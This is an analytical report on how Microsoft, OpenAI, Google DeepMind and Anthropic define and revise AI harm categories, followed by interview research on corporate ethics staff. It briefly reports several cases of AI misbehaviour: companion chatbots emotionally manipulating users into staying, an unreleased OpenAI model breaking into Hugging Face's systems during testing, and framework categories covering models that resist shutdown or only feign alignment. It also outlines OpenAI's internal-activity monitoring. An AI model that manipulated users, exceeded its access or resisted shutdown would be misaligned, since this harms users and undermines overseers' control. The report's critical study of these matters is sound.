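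Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, describes a Responsible AI Council that oversees the programme, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are vice presidents from across the business, including sales, so some of the people who oversee the rules also have to sell the products.

A product needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

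- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

These criteria are broad enough to include harms that nobody has listed individually. Microsoft reports more than 450 reviews in the year to June 2026 and over 1,900 submissions since 2019. One review covered Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already allowed it. The published account doesn't separate what the reviewers demanded from what the product team had already planned, so it isn't clear that the review changed the product.

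Microsoft breaks the 450 cases down by technology and type of customer. It says, for example, that more than 30% involved agents or similar automation. The breakdown doesn't include how many products the reviewers stopped or altered, which is the figure Rosenbacke and colleagues would want. A high number of reviews could mean that the office has a lot of influence or that it approves nearly everything.

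Over the past year Microsoft has also rewritten its Standard. Some requirements now apply to all its AI products and others only in particular situations, so that staff can add rules for a new danger without revising everything else. One addition is a Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The policy requires measures to prevent human-like behaviour and help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people.

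### An example: a companion chatbot that asks a user to stay

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) lists six manipulative tactics found in the replies of companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, when a user says goodbye. The tactics include implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and hinting at a reward for staying. To collect the replies, researchers had a language model play a human user on several companion apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, and say goodbye after four exchanges.

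Suppose a lonely man tells his AI companion that he is going to bed. It replies that it will be miserable without him and asks why he wants to leave. The table shows how this reply would fit into four of the lists.

| List | Where the reply fits | What happens as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human-computer interaction harms, including the exploitation of users' trust | Nothing automatic |
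| Slattery and colleagues | Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence | Nothing automatic, though an auditor could use the entry as a prompt |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | Manipulation | A company whose policy forbids it could act against a customer that built the chatbot on its model |
| Microsoft's Standard | Sensitive Interactions Policy, and possibly psychological injury under Sensitive Uses | For a Microsoft product, required safeguards and possibly a review before release |

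Only Microsoft's rules would require a chatbot's maker to address the problem in its own product, and they apply only to Microsoft. An acceptable use policy doesn't suit this case well because it governs customers, and the man has done nothing wrong. If the company that runs the app also built the model, there may be no customer to penalize.

Even under Microsoft's rules, the result would depend on someone's judgement. One clingy message probably isn't a "significant" psychological injury, but a product that sends such messages every night to isolated people might cause one. Microsoft's severe-risk framework also covers harmful manipulation, but it is meant for large-scale threats to national security or public safety. The company is discussing shared tests for psychological and social risks through MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks. These tests could eventually make such judgements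 more consistent.

The man's experience would also be easy to miss in the data. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reports that overreliance and loss of human agency make up 0.6% of the risks developers mention and 2% of recorded incidents. When a plea to stay comes every night, there is no single dramatic moment for a journalist to report, and the man may not think of it as harm.

The outcome of a complaint can also depend on a published list. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre, which handles fault reports, received over 11,000 submissions about AI and treated more than 600 as full safety or security cases. Staff classify reports using published categories of faults. They labelled 28% of cases "not a vulnerability" and a further 7.4% "not a safety harm". Some of those reports were probably mistaken, but a real harm that fits no category could get the same label.

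More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop Microsoft's new Standard, but the company also doesn't say who proposed the rule on emotional entanglement, whether anyone in product or sales objected, or what the drafters gave up to get agreement. The published wording could be the same whether researchers pressed for the rule because of studies like the one on companion apps or lawyers did because of lawsuits against chatbot companies.

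Enforcement is just as hard to judge from a policy's text. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* cautions that the number of risks a policy covers doesn't measure what a company does about them. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer often has no platform on which to enforce its rules. Outsiders could test a chatbot's goodbyes before and after a rule took effect, but they would still need to ask its developers why the replies had changed.

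## How companies revise their risk categories

A list of harms shows what a company had decided at one date. When it publishes a new version, anyone can compare the two to see which categories the company added or removed and what reason it gave. This comparison is more reliable than the company's own summary of the changes. For example, OpenAI's log of changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 has 12 entries, but it omits a change that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed within a day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported Adler's complaint that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models with extra training for a particular purpose.

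### OpenAI drops persuasion

In the first version of the framework, a "beta" from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated each one low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium for persuasion could write something about as convincing as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A model rated high could sway a whole country and dramatically affect elections. A model rated critical could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

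OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Its o1 model rated medium for persuasion, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). If it had rated one level higher, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that a revised framework would refine its thresholds and safeguards. The revision, published in April, also changed the list of categories. OpenAI now had "tracked" categories, which it measures before release, and "research" categories, which it studies because they might become dangerous later. The table traces each risk through both versions and the separate framework that OpenAI wrote in 2026 for Californian and European law.

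| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | Legal framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Listed, threat models still in development |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked | Listed, under loss of control |
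| Models that copy themselves or resist shutdown | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research | Listed, under loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion | Tracked | On neither list | Listed as harmful manipulation, with no tiers |

OpenAI gave a reason for each of these moves. It wrote that nobody can study nuclear weapons properly without classified information, and that its account of how self-copying models might cause disaster was not yet mature. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly govern how people use a model after release, and no level of persuasive ability would now oblige the company to hold a model back.

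OpenAI kept part of its old persuasion category under other names and dropped mainly the persuasion of the public. In 2023 it had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. In 2025 it put deception that undermines safeguards into one research category and social engineering by autonomous models into another.

### Applying the five criteria

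OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they fail. One such risk would be a government using a model to hold private, tailored conversations with millions of voters in another country.

To be plausible, a risk needs an identifiable path from the model's ability to severe harm. A persuasion campaign could inflame hatred between two ethnic groups until people started killing each other. That outcome depends on many people's choices, but it is believable enough that persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion.

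It is harder to judge whether persuasion meets the measurability criterion. OpenAI had been rating models for persuasion, so some measurement was possible. But the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a chatbot that shifts opinions in a short experiment might never cause harm as severe as a riot. A safety researcher anonymously told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

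OpenAI defines severe harm as death, grave injury or economic damage on a huge scale, so a manipulated election doesn't qualify unless it leads to one of these. OpenAI refers specifically to this definition in its explanation, so severity may be the criterion it had in mind. In 2023, though, it justified the high threshold for persuasion by the possible effect on elections and democracy.

The "net new" test seems easier to pass than its name suggests, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or cost. Propaganda is ancient, but in 2021 our imaginary government would have needed an enormous staff of fluent speakers to produce it on this scale. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had already expressed concern that models would make persuasive content almost free.

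The remaining requirement is that harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. Changing minds takes time and people can change them back, but someone influenced by a sufficiently persuasive model may not want to, and could resist attempts to correct the problem. An election result may also stand for years after voters have learned how it came about.

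Ordinary AI propaganda therefore does not clearly meet the criteria for severity and measurability, or the last criterion. The extreme persuasive ability that OpenAI labelled critical in 2023 could meet every criterion except perhaps measurability. I would have expected OpenAI to make persuasion a research category, since it created those categories for abilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Nuclear weapons are a research category even though they fail the criteria. OpenAI's case for leaving persuasion off both lists therefore depends on other policies and institutions being better placed to deal with it. That is reasonable for cheap propaganda, which any company's model can produce, but much less convincing for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

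Critics made several complaints to Goldman and Kahn. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states even if it isn't a catastrophe for everyone. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their systems "seem to be inching up" on them. The o1 rating gives this worry some basis, though it doesn't show OpenAI's motive. The anonymous researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with malicious persuasion.

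### Who could have objected

OpenAI uses the same process to decide on changes to the framework as it does for releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse these decisions. OpenAI kept this arrangement largely intact in 2025, so directors who disagreed with dropping persuasion from the framework had the formal power to restore it.

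Coggins and colleagues analysed what the text lets each of these people do. They found that it "requests" some safety measures but "demands" none, and that its priority list covers only 3 of the 24 risk categories in the MIT repository. Both results sound worse than they are. The method reserves "demand" for requirements that nobody can work around, which a voluntary policy could hardly impose, and OpenAI deals with many of the other 21 categories elsewhere. Their finding about the chief executive is stronger, because the framework expressly allows leadership to bypass its advisers.

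The 2025 revision also weakened the provision for adding categories. In 2023 OpenAI had called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the Preparedness team responsible for finding unlisted dangers and arguing for their inclusion. The new version provides for periodic reviews instead. thezvi objected that this replaces a search for unknown dangers with a process that can only add known ones. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company disputes a report that the team was disbanded in 2026.

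The beta framework required any team that wanted to change it to submit new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against the change. OpenAI was still working under those rules when it prepared the 2025 version, so a written case for removing persuasion probably exists. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has one entry on where persuasion would go and no information about who proposed or opposed the move.

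Revision histories usually don't show why a company changed its risk categories. The company writes its explanation after the decision, for customers, regulators and competitors, and people who backed the change for different reasons can all endorse it. The official reason may be the real one, or it may be the one the lawyers preferred. Unless someone releases the drafts or describes the internal debate, outsiders can't distinguish a change that everyone wanted from one that half the safety staff opposed.

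### Manipulation returns and the framework falls behind

Harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice lists, reappeared in OpenAI's legal framework in 2026. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other risks in that document, but none for manipulation. It acknowledges this gap, calling its approach "exploratory" and repeating that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts something like this, with outside demands changing a company's list of risks faster than its daily work.

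OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came under pressure that summer. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was also finding signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity.

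News reports called what followed a rewrite of the framework, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said only that the company would "evolve" it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Detectors would now check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, generated. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

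All this concerns how OpenAI trains and contains its models, and the August announcement doesn't change the list of harms or mention persuasion. It also came late by the company's own standard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique from the time, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out what to do at that level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it, but the post still linked to the 2025 framework, so the company seems not to have updated the framework first.

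### Emotional reliance becomes a test

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its baseline safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance, in which a person shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

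OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or giving advice. In its five-step process, OpenAI maps the possible harms and starts measuring them before it reviews its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and measures again. The clinicians could therefore improve a definition, but OpenAI decided which problems to bring to them. It doesn't name the person or committee that approved the new categories.

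The company also estimated how often these problems appear in ChatGPT.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The percentages are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because rare conditions are hard to count. If 1,500 of a million users really were heavily attached to the chatbot, a detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would add about 1,000 people to the count. Missed cases would lower the count.

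Expert clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two raters who each approved half the replies at random would still agree half the time. The clinicians were judging what the model ought to say, so their agreement doesn't measure how reliably they could identify a user who has become dependent.

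OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from 3 October. In automated tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health. A language model graded the replies, and OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. Human experts found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, but they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o.

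Clinicians supplied much of the judgement behind the test, but it checks whether a reply contains disallowed content, so for now the harm is defined the way a moderator would define it. A model could pass every time while its users kept spending their evenings with it instead of their friends. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a critical newspaper article, raised the related problem that the empathy and compliance which make the product engaging may also create risk. OpenAI doesn't give a score below which it would delay a release.

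The new category gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it can deal with persuasion and related risks outside the Preparedness Framework. It also fits Widder's argument that concerns get further when they come with numbers, since the definition, the prevalence estimate and the benchmark appeared together. Lawsuits against chatbot companies may also have played a part, as they may have with Microsoft's rule on emotional entanglement.

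### Google removes one set of limits and adds another

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, or for other uses likely to cause harm. It made these promises after an outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract that it then declined to renew (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). Google removed the promises on 4 February 2025. The replacement calls for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with user goals, social responsibility and international law (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

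The old wording listed things Google would not make. The new wording lets Google make any of them if it judges its own oversight appropriate. An outsider who learned of a weapons contract could have shown that Google had broken the old rule, but would struggle to show that it had broken the new one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the official reasons in a blog post. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, quotes their statement that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, and notes that the post didn't highlight the removal. Hassabis and Manyika also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. That argument supports some military work, but it does little to explain why Google dropped the pledge on surveillance,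 which had only ruled out surveillance beyond accepted norms.

A letter from Senator Markey's office criticised the explanation as vague. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause, and the two names on the blog post don't show who made the decision.

Meanwhile, Google was expanding its list of severe risks. The first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the archived summary of Google DeepMind (2024). Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 on the same day that Google dropped the weapons pledge. That version dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

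Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of the manipulation risk: models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI had dropped a similar risk five months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's framework are both meant for severe risks, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether to include manipulation. When it announced the addition, Google DeepMind (2025) credited work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions. The EU's code may also have contributed.

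Google has since shown that manipulation is at least partly testable. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, one talks to a model that has no explicit instruction to steer them, and one talks to a model told to steer them. The researchers then measure attitudes again, observe how participants behave, and record how often the model tries to manipulate them and whether it succeeds. This weakens the argument that nobody can evaluate persuasion before release, though an effect in an experiment is far from proof that a model could swing an election.

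Google DeepMind calls its threshold for manipulation "exploratory", the same word OpenAI uses. It kept the threshold in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, released in April 2026, and added a "tracked" level for models' stealth and awareness of their situation. Version 3.1 was the only version released without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

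### Anthropic's dimensions and scaling policy

In April 2025, Anthropic set out five dimensions of harm in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*: physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. For each one, staff consider factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how long it would last. The dimensions easily cover emotional reliance and manipulation. But they have no thresholds, so a serious psychological harm doesn't automatically trigger any action.

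Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does have thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 Anthropic largely gave up the promise to stop on its own, and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Time* described this as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. The revision mainly changed what Anthropic promises to do about the risks it lists, rather than which risks it lists.

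## Interviews and fieldwork with ethics staff

Published revisions rarely show who objected to a change or why the objection failed. People who took part in those arguments can say more, and researchers have published interviews with them since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's usual term for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI products. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them.

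More than 120 of the studies report that companies give ethics work lower priority than building and releasing AI. This count doesn't show how many companies do so. The reviewers counted each study that mentioned the problem, regardless of how many participants had raised it, and researchers probably return to the same fairly small group of specialists.

The review also reports progress. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their own work. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, more interviewees have described specialised jobs and routine fairness tests, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards performance targets. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so part of the change could come from who agreed to talk. Deng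 and colleagues also cite a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. The interviewees also thought that attitudes to AI ethics had become more serious.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, including Hanna Wallach and Solon Barocas, who helped introduce the idea of allocative harm. All nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Microsoft might welcome a finding that the field is becoming more professional, while the reviewers' colleagues in responsible AI might welcome one that it needs more staff, so the direction of any bias is hard to judge.

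### Who the researchers talked to

The "ethics owners" whom Moss and Metcalf interviewed and observed in Silicon Valley face several tensions that they must manage but can't resolve. Their own ethics may differ from the company's. They find it easier to argue for limiting a harm than for a change that would benefit users. Their industry also wants solutions it can apply everywhere, but ethical harms depend heavily on context. This last tension is a problem for anyone writing a harm taxonomy, because a team may learn little about its own product from a category broad enough for every team. More than 100 of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues report that guidance and tools are too abstract to use in real projects.

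Four interview studies give more detail on how ethics staff negotiate. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked in late 2019 what helped or hindered responsible AI work inside organisations. Ali and colleagues looked at how staff without formal authority, whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs", try to change their companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, used interviews from February to July 2023 to ask whether new ethics procedures change products. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy*, studied what advocates of responsible AI say to persuade their colleagues.

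| Study | Interviews | Employers | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 19 organisations; 21 of the interviewees were in the US | 15 had official responsible AI roles and 11 volunteered their time |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | 21 had worked on responsible AI and 4 on other machine learning |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | 8 technology companies; all interviewees were in the US | 21 were full-time employees and 5 were contractors or volunteers |
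| Duran and colleagues | 22 | 16 people from one company and 6 from other organisations | 8 had responsible AI in their job descriptions |

In all four studies, the researchers asked prepared questions, followed up on interesting answers and sorted what they heard into themes. Sixteen of the advocates in *RAI Advocacy* were colleagues of two of its authors, who list Microsoft as their employer. The authors think this made these advocates more candid, though it could also have made some of them careful about criticising the company.

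None of these studies follows a single dispute from beginning to end, so a typical sequence of events has to be pieced together from accounts given at different companies.

### Raising a concern

A concern often starts with one person. Rakova and colleagues describe volunteers who, on top of their normal jobs, investigated possible bias in models close to release. One participant took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. An advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues raised concerns by putting up a hand in meetings about something else.

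Lists of harms make the choice of which AI systems to examine less dependent on chance. Eleven of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed talked about harm taxonomies, risk guidelines or similar frameworks, which ethics teams develop to rank a company's AI systems and decide which to examine first. Ethics staff at some companies therefore have some power to define harms and influence what gets attention, but writing the categories doesn't let them decide what the company does about those harms.

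Some concerns never reach this stage because the ethics team doesn't know enough about the product. One interviewee said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another had to write software to scrape data from the company's own product because the product team hadn't provided access to a realistic version for testing.

### Translating it

Product teams work towards targets such as revenue or monthly users, and they are more likely to act on a concern when someone can express it in similar terms. Ali and colleagues report that engineers who were shown a fairness test would ask what score they had to reach: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor the company had set one. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, was on a team looking for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more money than restricting it. He saw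 no such proof while he was there, and without it the company kept putting engagement first.

Turning a harm into a number can also change which harm is measured. One social media company started with a concern about discrimination but had no data on users' race or gender. Its ethics team instead measured differences between individual users' experiences, hoping that reducing these would also reduce differences between groups. This was a sensible way round the missing data, but the overall figure could improve while a small minority still got bad service, and nobody would know which minority it was.

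Training may reinforce the preference for numbers. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, all current or former industry researchers, interviewed 16 people who build AI products and 24 who develop training for them. They found that training materials favoured measurement, software tools and company procedures, although many participants wanted to learn more about how AI affects people in society. This is consistent with Widder's argument that ethical concerns have more influence when they look like engineering.

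Advocates can also present their concerns as legal risks or customer complaints. One advocate told Duran and colleagues how to approach an executive motivated by customer feedback. The advocate would find out who usually supplies that feedback, organise customer sessions on responsible AI, and have that person present the results.

### Bargaining with the product team

Ahlawat and colleagues describe an ethics team that wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered this functionality an exciting selling point and refused to reduce it, but after some argument it accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. If this account is accurate, the ethics team had some influence, because the product changed after its objection. But the account comes from one applied scientist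 on the ethics side, and the product team might say it had already planned some of those limits.

The same scientist summarised the instructions for a major launch as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The ethics team had three months. The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so this account is good evidence for the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

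Much of the bargaining is about time and money, which product managers control. Ali and colleagues give the example of a faulty dataset that somebody has to pay to relabel or replace. If the company hasn't set money aside for ethics work, the ethics team may have to ask the product team to pay from its own budget. Interviewees said they had better results when they joined a project at the design stage, but product teams often consulted them after training the model.

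One way to compromise is to agree which problems the product team must fix before launch and which can wait for a later version. Another is to use a quick fix. One company blocked a list of words before public demonstrations of new products, but the list broke other systems there. An interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* thought product teams would choose such fixes "9 times out of 10" if responsible AI specialists weren't involved.

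More broadly, the study found that ethics staff have much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't usually interfere with a product team's goals, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. A company can therefore have a detailed harm taxonomy and good tests for every category without being any more willing to act on the results.

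### Escalating or dropping it

If the product team refuses, the ethics team can go to more senior people. Advocates told Duran and colleagues that they worked their way up the management chain, getting support at each level. They prepared one page or a few slides that a sympathetic manager could use to argue their case in meetings they wouldn't attend. Several people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that executives who shared their goals had helped push through fixes that a product leader opposed.

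In these accounts, influence depended heavily on rank. Several participants told Rakova and colleagues that their concerns were heard because of their seniority, while a data scientist who volunteered on responsible AI said that more senior people made the decisions. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it was getting in the way of a launch. *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article about the same interviews from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds that the manager in charge sometimes refused when ethics teams asked for a delay.

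Many concerns go no further, but some come back. Two people who had worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had known before release about certain problems that later dominated the news, but hadn't made fixing them a priority. During a public crisis, ethics staff suddenly get more control for a time, and work they start then can continue afterward. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content in high-risk periods, such as elections or unrest, and this led to a broader project on sensitive content.

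Ethics staff at most of these companies could not stop a launch on their own. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, available at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors. The participants were a self-selected group of people interested in responsible AI. It's hard to imagine a large company giving every employee an unconditional veto, and a mandatory review is more realistic. One advocate in *RAI Advocacy* described a committee that sets a minimum standard products must meet before they ship.

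### Which arguments work

Ahlawat and colleagues identify three arguments that ethics staff use to get product teams to act. Each helps with some harms but is of little use for others.

| Argument | Why it can work | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires this, or soon will | It names a regulator and a cost, and a lawyer can overrule an executive | Harms that no current or likely law covers |
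| This will make the product better | It matches goals the product team already has | Harms to small groups, and harms whose remedy would hurt the product's results |
| This is a public crisis | Executives want a quick fix and accept more interference | Problems that haven't yet become a scandal |

Some participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues also raised hypothetical crises in meetings, asking questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about …?" ProPublica is an investigative news organisation.

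Many ethics staff avoid the word "ethics". Kate, who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" either, and presented herself to product teams as someone who could improve what they were building. Some advocates in *RAI Advocacy* talked about good design or asked colleagues to imagine what could go wrong over the next year. Duran and colleagues list 14 such strategies, which is a useful record of what experienced people do, but they didn't test whether any of the strategies changed a product.

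These tactics make it harder to measure influence by counting changed decisions, the method Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. If an ethics specialist gets a harmful feature removed by calling it bad design, the company's records may not show that ethics was involved. The count could also be too high. One advocate told a product team that its earlier decision not to run AI on confidential emails was "actually an RAI mitigation" (RAI means responsible AI). This was a friendly way to show colleagues that they were already doing some of the work, but a company that counted the decision as a success for its responsible AI staff would be crediting them with a decision the product team made without their help.

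Business arguments also limit which harms ethics staff can pursue. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a fix has no near-term legal justification and would clearly make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer who wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement met resistance because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect the product team's main targets.

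A fix that protects the company can create a different harm. If a system blocks every output containing certain words for identity groups, it's less likely to produce an insult that ends up in the news, but it also removes mentions of those groups. Shelby and colleagues count this erasure as representational harm.

An ethics team that relied on these arguments would struggle with the companion chatbot that begs a lonely man not to go to bed. The plea may increase the time he spends with the product, so a product team could count it as a success. A legal argument would work only if a law or lawsuit made the company worry about emotional dependence, and a crisis would arise only if somebody noticed the problem. An ethics specialist could say that manipulated users will eventually lose trust in the company, but the extra engagement would probably show up in the figures much sooner.

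Some ethics staff don't see business arguments as a compromise. Several people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that is accurate and works consistently for everyone. The scientist who received the discouraging instructions before a launch still thought that product managers should make the final decision, because they also have to consider cost and usefulness. That view is reasonable when the harm falls on users who can judge the product and leave, but less convincing when it falls on people who never chose to use the product, because the manager's figures won't include them.

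### Why regulation strengthens ethics staff

Legal risk was the most effective argument available to ethics staff in the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues. A law attaches a definite penalty to a speculative harm and specifies who can impose it. The law can also settle questions that ethics staff would otherwise have to negotiate with every team, such as what counts as an acceptable difference in error rates. Some companies had created entire teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer because existing or expected laws required it.

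Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how AI practitioners rank concerns. Privacy came first in all four, but the rankings of fairness and transparency varied between studies. The reviewers connect privacy's top ranking with existing privacy laws, which seems likely, although practitioners may also find privacy easier to define.

But a legal requirement doesn't guarantee competent work. In a few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise. Some people Ali and colleagues interviewed also worried that uniform rules could make things worse, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic data.

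Ethics staff aren't always the ones who gain from a new law. At one company, a team that had worked on transparency and explaining AI decisions moved to legal compliance. A member told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team was now doing the right thing for the company "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Abbott's theory of professions predicts this kind of change when lawyers take over a problem.

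Ahlawat and colleagues also see a risk that regulators will gradually accept companies' own procedures as proof of compliance, as Edelman described in American civil rights law. They therefore want regulation to set specific requirements. A rule that only required companies to assess "relevant harms" would leave them the most important choice, which is deciding what harms are relevant.

### Personal risk

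When a company has no set procedure for objections, the person who objects bears the risk personally. Dave, who had started AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to find a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower. He realised that "there were really no protections in place for me." Other interviewees said that promotions depended on launches and product targets, so colleagues who helped the ethics team could also damage their careers.

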